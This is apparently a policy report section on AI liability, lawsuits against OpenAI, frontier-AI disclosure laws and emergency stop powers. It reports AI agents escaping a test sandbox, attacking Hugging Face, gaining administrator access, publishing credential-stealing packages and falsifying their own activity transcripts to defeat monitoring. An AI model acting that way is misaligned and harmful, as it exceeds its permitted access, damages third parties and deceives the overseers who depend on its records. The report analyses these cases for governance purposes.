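Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the bill lets victims add up deaths, injuries and property damage over 12 months, so a hundred separate deaths that one company's chatbots caused within a year would count. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. It also could not use contracts to pass the cost to the businesses that build on its model. The bill exempts those businesses, along with ordinary users and universities. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that company would then have to recover the others' shares.

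The bill solves the problem of proving breach, but victims would still have to show that the model caused the disaster. It also leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved. The developer doesn't have to carry insurance, so the firm in the earlier example would still face only $10 billion of a $100 billion expected harm.

Some legislators want to limit liability instead. Under an Illinois bill, SB 3444, a developer could avoid liability for large-scale harm if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported OpenAI's support for the bill in April. A careless developer that published these reports could therefore avoid paying for a disaster, which is very generous given that negligence law is meant to make careless people pay for the harm they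 cause.

### Insurance and shared liability

Weil also recommends requiring developers to buy insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. An insurer that could lose billions would examine a developer's safety work before setting a price. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy wouldn't be allowed to train or release its model, so insurers could stop a developer less cautious than they are.

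Insurers are currently wary of covering AI. EconoFact, an economics website, reports that they lack reliable data on AI losses, and cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits. Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity. Its insurance didn't fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The think tank CSIS says in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that for many businesses, activities they cannot insure are "effectively prohibited". A law requiring cover for a full catastrophe would therefore amount to a ban, at least for now.

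A smaller requirement would affect small companies most. If the law required $100 billion of cover, a fair premium against the 1% risk would be $1 billion a year. That would add a tenth to the expected harm the trillion-dollar firm already faces. A start-up worth $1 billion otherwise faces only $10 million of the expected harm, so its premium would be a hundred times that.

The American nuclear industry combines insurance with a pool and a cap. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each large nuclear plant carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Their liability ends there, and Congress has promised to consider what to do about any remaining costs. The pool gives each operator a reason to care about the safety of the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island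 accident in 1979, the operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants.

Victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, nearly 12 times the American limit. The same limit would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion AI disaster. Legislators who adopted the scheme for AI would do better to keep the pool but drop the cap.

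If five frontier firms worth $1 trillion each had to pay for one another's disasters without limit, victims could collect up to $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. A careless firm would still lose only its own $1 trillion, so its incentive to be careful wouldn't change. But its four rivals would each face an expected loss of $10 billion from its conduct, which would give them a strong reason to demand inspections. The law would have to let the firms inspect one another without colluding on prices. Shared liability would also be hard on a careful company bankrupted by a careless rival.

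The table compares these rules for the 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss.

| Rule | Expected cost to the careless firm | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | At most $10 billion | Victims must prove carelessness, and most of the loss goes unpaid |
| Strict liability | At most $10 billion | Most of the loss goes unpaid |
| Punitive damages for near misses | About $100 billion, if about ten accidents come first | There may be no small accidents, or no agreed estimate of the risk |
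| Compulsory cover of $100 billion | About $11 billion, including the premium | Insurers may refuse to sell it |
| Unlimited pool of five firms | $10 billion, plus $40 billion for its rivals | Half the loss goes unpaid, and careful firms pay for careless ones |

### Why liability may have to come second

Van der Merwe and colleagues support liability for AI developers but would choose regulation if they had to pick one. Tort law can't make a company guard against losses larger than its assets, whereas a regulator can order the precaution. Tort law also deals badly with harms such as election interference, which don't translate easily into injury or property damage.

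Courts are also slow, and a case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Most cases end in settlements, which create no precedent. By the time appeal judges had decided what care a developer owed in 2026, the models involved would be long obsolete. Courts also cannot compensate anyone after human extinction. Weil's scheme avoids this last problem by making developers pay earlier, but only if small accidents happen first.

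Liability can be hard to enforce when harm crosses borders. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply to any model that people could use from within the state, wherever its developer was based. But a foreign developer with no American assets or customers could ignore a judgment, because the court would have nothing to seize.

Developers that publish their models' weights are especially hard to hold liable. Other people copy and alter the model, so victims may be unable to tell whose version caused the harm, and the original developer may be abroad or bankrupt. The institute's bill would make such a developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version for five years after release. This would discourage some dangerous releases but also useful ones, because the developer earns little from free copies and would be liable for such harm from any of them.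 The time limit is also odd, since downloaded weights remain just as available after it expires.

These objections are convincing reasons not to rely on liability alone, but they don't show that regulation makes liability unnecessary. Officials may miss a danger, or industry may win them over. Courts in many states are harder to lobby than one agency, and they can judge each accident on its facts without waiting for an updated rule. Liability also gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require, unless legislators make compliance a complete defence. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise caution before doing that, which seems sound while AI safety rules are new and mostly untested.

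### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers activities that unreasonably interfere with a community's health or safety. It doesn't seek compensation for victims. Under these laws, Bonta doesn't have to prove any particular victim's loss, and the judge can act before a disaster happens.

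The California Attorney General's complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that in another incident agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. The complaint accuses the company of misleading the public by promising secure testing and robust monitoring while failing to follow its own internal policies. It says OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with published material and a few dozen redacted messages.

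Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance, change its practices and pay civil penalties. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the risky practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so changes to OpenAI's testing would probably matter more than the fines unless the court counted very many violations.

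OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that since the breach OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. As the tugboat owners discovered, sharing a problem with other companies isn't a complete defence, but it may persuade a judge that the difficulty is partly scientific.

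Public nuisance claims have had mixed success against whole industries. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made companies pay to remove lead paint from old homes, which would protect children not yet poisoned. But in 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company had no control over its drugs after selling them. That objection is much weaker against OpenAI, which ran the agents itself.

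In a newsletter on November 22, Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling in the lawsuit had been reported by early December.

### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court under the Unfair Competition Law. They want a far more drastic order, one forbidding the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research on more capable ones.

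The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning about insurance, and it argues that the companies have no reliable way to control what they build. These statements help show that the danger is foreseeable, but they don't identify a law that the companies break merely by training a better model. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits argue the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems.

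Private plaintiffs under this law must also have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. That argument has some promise, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the day after the filing that no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Meanwhile, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. A company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, without the court's permission it would need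 to escape an injunction.

### What courts can order before a catastrophe

Courts generally can't award compensation for an injury that nobody has suffered, so their main tool before a catastrophe is the injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing something. A California judge deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and compares the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Violating the order can lead to fines or jail.

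In Bonta's case, a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests properly, assign staff to watch them, and report every escape to an independent monitor. The breach has shown what can go wrong, the precautions are known, and the monitor could check whether OpenAI was taking them.

A freeze on capability would be much harder to justify and supervise. The judge would have to find that models that don't yet exist are too dangerous to build, weigh that danger against the medicines and other benefits they might bring, and decide whether a model that improves at programming but gets worse at biology is "more capable". California judges can decline to issue orders that would require them to make complex economic policy. Even the narrower request about AI-run research would require a judge to decide how much human direction is enough. A freeze would also bind only the companies in the case, so a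 Chinese developer or an American newcomer could still build more capable models.

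## Disclosure, audits and incident reports

Courts and regulators rely on evidence that usually only the developer has. Until Hugging Face and OpenAI published their accounts of the July breach, outsiders could not know how OpenAI had isolated its tests or what its agents had done. Officials can't sensibly order better tests if they don't know how a company tests its models. Legislators have therefore begun by requiring developers to document their safety practices, publish much of that documentation, and report serious incidents to the government.

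If a company promises in a written plan to test every model for biological risks and then skips a test, officials can penalise the broken promise without proving that the model was dangerous. Publication lets customers, investors and researchers compare companies. Confidential reports can include details that would help attackers if published, such as an unpatched security flaw. None of these duties requires a model to be safe, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. It identifies California, New York and Illinois as the three states with such laws.

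### The duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the framework must explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. These large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.

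New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's briefing, lists what the March 2026 amendment removed: a yearly outside audit, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and special protection for whistleblowers. The amendment also requires large developers to file a statement identifying their main owners, and to pay towards the regulator's costs, before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can write further reporting rules, a power that California did not give its own agency.

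*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, says that signatories of the EU's Code promise to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that none of their models has reached, and to forecast when a model will reach it. They also promise to give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, and a detailed report on each model before release. For a new model, California's officials receive only the version of the report that the company publishes.

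| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; older models have until August 2, 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
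| Safety framework | Large developers publish it and review it yearly | Same | Goes to the AI Office; developers publish a summary where needed |
| Risk assessment | Large developers publish a summary with each new model | Same | Full report to the AI Office before release |
| Outside checks | No audit; large developers describe their use of outside assessors | Same | Free access to models for independent evaluators |
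| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who handle safety incidents | General labour law | EU whistleblower law, plus promises in the Code |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, and the new office for ownership statements | European Commission |
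| Main penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York's 72-hour reporting period can start as soon as a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the period began.

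SB 53 fines only large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model would also have to report incidents, but the statute sets no penalty for failing to do so. The fines are also small for large developers. Suppose a developer expects to lose $50 million in business if it reports an incident, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the state would find out if it didn't. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine for hiding the incident is $100,000. Under the EU's limit, a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, so its expected fine would be up to $150 million and reporting would be cheaper.

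The Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, written after that date, notes that the Commission plans to focus on monitoring whether signatories follow the Code. The paper describes a report from OpenAI to the AI Office but mentions no fine, recall or other use of the new powers.

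Employees are another source of information when a company stays silent. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to each person who uses it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these rules protect only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who works on the chat window and discovers a concealed escape would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

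### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

In California, probably not. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
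- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody is known to have been hurt in the breach and the damage was small, so deception is the only remaining ground for reporting it. The Institute for Law & AI reports that some agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. The statute excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so that exclusion probably doesn't apply. The deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of mass death or a billion-dollar loss. A cautious company might have decided that it did and reported the breach, but a company that disagreed would have had a good defence.

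The statute also may not have covered the model chiefly responsible. The Institute notes that public data don't show whether OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 operations.

Other parts of SB 53 may matter more. A large developer must follow its published framework, whether or not anyone is hurt. If the lapses alleged in California's complaint also broke promises in OpenAI's framework, the company could owe up to $1 million per violation, even though it had no duty to report the breach.

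The answer under EU law is less certain, although OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the breach. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

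The drafters wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The only part of it that could plausibly cover the breach is harm to property, and in this part of the Act "property" seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, OpenAI had nothing to report, because copying datasets and exposing credentials does no physical damage.

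The Commission interprets the duty more broadly. Its guidelines and the Code, which OpenAI signed, both include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. One of the guidelines' examples is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure system. The Institute infers that a model can be the attacker in a reportable breach as well as the target. Neither document binds a court, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets legislation partly by its purpose, and the duty's purpose is to keep regulators informed of systemic risks, so the broad reading is the better one. A company that had relied on the Act's wording would still have a reasonable argument against a fine.

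The Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said it did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it publicly on July 9, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Because the Act covers incidents that a model leads to "directly or indirectly", Sol's involvement is probably enough to require a report. To be useful, that report would also have to describe the unreleased model. OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting the incident if the unreleased model had acted alone.

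OpenAI did not report another incident, from May, in which its agents flooded the software library RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

A stricter reporting deadline would have changed little in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21. Counting from when OpenAI found evidence of the escape, the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would have fallen around July 23 or 24, and a 72-hour deadline on July 21 or 22. The longer delay came earlier, when OpenAI took a week or more to notice the escape. Reporting rules can't shorten that delay unless they also require companies to look for escapes.

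### Amending SB 53

After the breach, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which told California's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control of this kind. Only legislation can amend SB 53, and no resulting amendment had been reported by early December. The next legislative session opens on December 7, and a new governor takes office in January.

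The Institute for Law & AI has proposed detailed amendments in response to the order. Its highest priority is to make four events reportable whether or not anyone is harmed: unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, and damage to critical infrastructure. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look. The other proposals would:

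- let the Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of incident by regulation;
- cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below 10^26 operations or still in training;
- require reports of near misses and of anything else the developer considers important to public safety;
- let the state compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved and publish findings, with developers keeping evidence for five years;
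- replace the summaries of internal-use assessments with quarterly risk reports;
- let officials warn other developers that have the same weakness.

The current law gives officials very little information to investigate with. A report only has to include a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and a note of whether internal use was involved. Adding information later is optional. The law also doesn't allow the state to pass a report to a rival developer whose sandbox has the same flaw, though a quick warning may be the most useful result of a report.

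Defining incidents by observable events is a clear improvement, since an engineer can tell that an agent left its sandbox without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. It would also produce more reports. OpenAI alone has reportedly admitted dozens of losses of control, and "circumvention" could include an agent that reads one file it was told to leave alone. If every such case required a full report, officials might miss the serious ones, so a short form for minor cases would help. The duty to report near misses that a developer considers important is weak, because the developer can avoid it by never deciding that they are important.

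Federal experience also suggests that defining which incidents must be reported can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. California could reduce the risk of a similar delay by writing the main categories of incidents into the statute and using regulations only to add to them.

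### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would combine disclosure with outside checks. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors from both parties, including Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan lists no action on the bill since July.

The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Theft of model weights and loss of control would no longer have to cause death or injury to be reportable, so the Hugging Face breach would have been reportable if any of the escaped models met the computing threshold.

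Large developers would have additional duties. A developer would count as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. This would include a heavily funded laboratory with few customers, which SB 53 would not treat as large. Large developers would have to publish a framework that met federal minimum requirements and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed it. The auditor could not have a financial stake in the developer, and its pay could not depend on the result.

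A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that only these developers would have outsiders judge whether their safety practices are adequate. An ordinary auditor would only check whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could still pass.

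The text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the verifier to report at least every six months and to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This stops the developer from negotiating over a draft before officials see it. The verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

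The verifier's standard would be very difficult to apply, however. Under the bill, protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Without reliable probabilities, two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer would have a strong incentive to hire the more optimistic one.

The bill would let the government collect up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a developer that failed to make a required report for a month could owe 30 times California's maximum for a single violation. Its rule on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only knowingly inaccurate statements in a developer's reports on new models, whereas SB 53 also covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk made elsewhere. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible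 Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Congress would need to add one before displacing state laws such as SB 53.

On November 19, Trahan proposed changes to the bill, including independent evaluators and orders to correct faults. Such orders would fill a gap in the July version, which lets the Commerce Secretary restrict a model only if the catastrophic risk is imminent.

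### Whether disclosure changes conduct

SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, which is too short to show whether it has made models safer. Older disclosure laws provide better evidence. In 2010, Congress required mining companies listed on stock exchanges to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the government already published those records online. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with others and found that the rule reduced injuries by about 13%. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that identity theft caused by data breaches fell by about 6% after states required companies to tell customers about breaches.

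Later research has undermined other results. Los Angeles restaurants began displaying hygiene grades in 1998, and an early study credited the grades with cutting hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across the region before the grades were introduced.

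Investors can count and compare the injuries that mining companies report. AI companies' frameworks are mostly prose, and a company will have a clean record on catastrophes until its first one. Counts of smaller incidents are the closest equivalent, but a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. If customers and journalists took a higher count as proof of worse conduct, the more careful company would suffer for publishing it. Disclosure is therefore more likely to change companies' conduct if officials can investigate what is reported than if it relies on public pressure alone.

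Critics also object that companies set their own standards. SB 53 lets a developer choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards, then fines it for breaking its own framework. A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, and it can weaken an existing promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Even Anthropic, which is known for its safety work, has dropped earlier promises to slow down unilaterally. The publication requirement does let the public see such changes, which a company could otherwise make privately. The federal bill's minimum requirements would limit how weak a framework could become, if the Commerce Department made them strict.

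Critics also complain that disclosures reveal little. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security details and keep the full version themselves. The FRONTIER Act would send the government an unredacted copy, a simple change that California could make too. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will see only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Because there are only a few frontier developers, those totals could easily be made uninformative. The Institute for Law & AI identifies a worse problem with the internal-use summaries. A developer sends only the assessments it chooses to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns by investigating less.

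Outside auditors can correct some of this if they are really independent. Accountants learned this from Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for the company in 2000 than from auditing it. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time of the events. The breach supports the point about records. An auditor who arrived in August and relied on the agents' own transcripts could have been reading forgeries, so developers need logs that their agents can't alter.

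The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that tested a different arrangement. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. But under the FRONTIER Act developers would still choose and pay their auditors and verifiers, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Congress could instead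 require the Commerce Department to assign the auditors and verifiers and collect their fees.

Some critics fear that companies will cite their published frameworks to avoid blame. SB 53 guards against this by stating that its duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other laws, such as the laws California has used to sue OpenAI. The worry is much more justified for bills such as Illinois's SB 3444, which would make publishing the right reports part of a defence against liability.

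Limited protection from penalties might still produce better reports. The Institute suggests that the EU could protect companies from sanctions for incidents they report, as aviation regulators do. In the United States, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the pilot is an individual admitting a mistake, while an AI developer may have created the danger by cutting its security budget. Full immunity would let the developer avoid a penalty for that decision simply by reporting the incident. Regulators could instead reduce fines for incidents reported promptly and raise them for incidents concealed, which would reward candour without reducing any compensation owed to the people harmed.

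## Approval before release, stop orders and bans

A developer can meet every reporting duty and still release a dangerous model. Stronger laws would restrict the model's training or release. The mildest would make a developer answer in court for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the most severe would ban building superintelligence. No American statute yet imposes any of these measures on frontier models, but members of Congress proposed several of them in the second half of 2026. The table shows the usual design of each measure.

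| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty not to release | Unreasonable risk of mass harm | The developer, then a court if the state sues | Safety tests, the developer's own protocol, industry practice | Ordinary appeal to a higher court |
| Emergency stop order | Serious and immediate danger | A senior official | Whatever officials can gather in hours or days | After the order takes effect |
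| Licence | Every release, or every training run, above a threshold | A regulator | Tests by the developer and by outsiders | A court reviews a refusal while the model stays unreleased |
| Conditional pause | A model crosses a set danger level | A regulator | Capability tests, records of computing power | A court reviews whether the condition was met |
| Prohibition | Any attempt to build the banned system | The legislature, then courts | Records of computing power and research | Only over whether the ban is valid and covers the system |

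### A duty not to release

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's original RAISE Act contained a similar ban, which the amendment of March 2026 removed. Both bills applied the idea of negligence before an accident instead of after it. Developers would have judged their own models, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who judged carelessly. Under SB 1047, a first serious violation could have cost a developer up to 10% of the price of the computing power used in training, or up to $100 million if that computing power cost $1 billion.

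A court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, and experts could easily disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred. SB 1047 gave judges firmer criteria than such estimates. According to Wood, writing for Louisiana State University's law review, they would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with industry standards. A developer that skipped its own biological tests could therefore have lost even if no one proved how large the risk was.

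The main weakness of such a duty is that nobody outside the company has to examine the model before release, and a lawsuit takes months at best. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, a judge can still order the company to withdraw it. If the weights have been published, such an order cannot remove the copies other people have already downloaded. Arbel and colleagues note that Llama 2, an open model Meta released in 2023, was a file of about 140 gigabytes, which fits on most modern smartphones and takes a little over an hour to download.

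US senators have been negotiating a draft bill that would let the government stop the release of certain AI models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft, discussed by the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would also require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. In September the senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted government experts to do the testing, while Cruz favoured "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

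*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Nearly three months later, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed three serious federal bills on frontier AI, and that bill was not among them.

### Emergency stop orders

An emergency order halts a model that is already running or about to be released. Besides the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model, four recent proposals contain one:

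- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and a Republican, would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger", in the words of one sponsor in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline appeared on November 19, and Targeted News Service dates the full draft to December 2.
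- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to maintain the ability to slow or shut down their models, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).
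- A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would allow a block only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control.
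- California officials recommended on November 18 that the state acquire the power to order an immediate shutdown. The governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence is enough. Suppose switching off a model for a week would cost its developer and users $1.4 billion, and the model might otherwise cause a million deaths. On expected losses alone, the order would be worthwhile at a probability of about 1 in 10,000, yet few judges would call a danger that unlikely "imminent", so a trigger using that word could block the order. Under a looser trigger, an official could claim odds that small for almost any model, because nobody can measure them.

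A list of observable events would be a better trigger. For example, the law could allow a short halt whenever a model has left its sandbox and its developer can't account for every copy. By contrast, Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's narrow trigger might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now.

In a real emergency, a stop order has to take effect before the company can appeal. American federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A stop order with the same limit would force officials to produce their evidence within two weeks.

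A stop order also has to be workable. If a hospital uses a model to process patient records, someone must know what will happen when the model is shut down, and Bureau of AI recommends testing shutdown procedures in advance. A stop order cannot shut down copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Licensing

Under licensing, a developer cannot release a model until officials approve it, whereas a power to block allows the release unless officials act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the checking.

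The SAFE AI Act would come close to licensing. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against federal standards before any release or internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Covering internal use is an improvement, since a model OpenAI had not released did most of the damage to Hugging Face. But most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizons of AI models would grow 32-fold in that period.

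Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act. None of them would displace stronger state laws, and only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Any bill that this Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on January 3, 2027.

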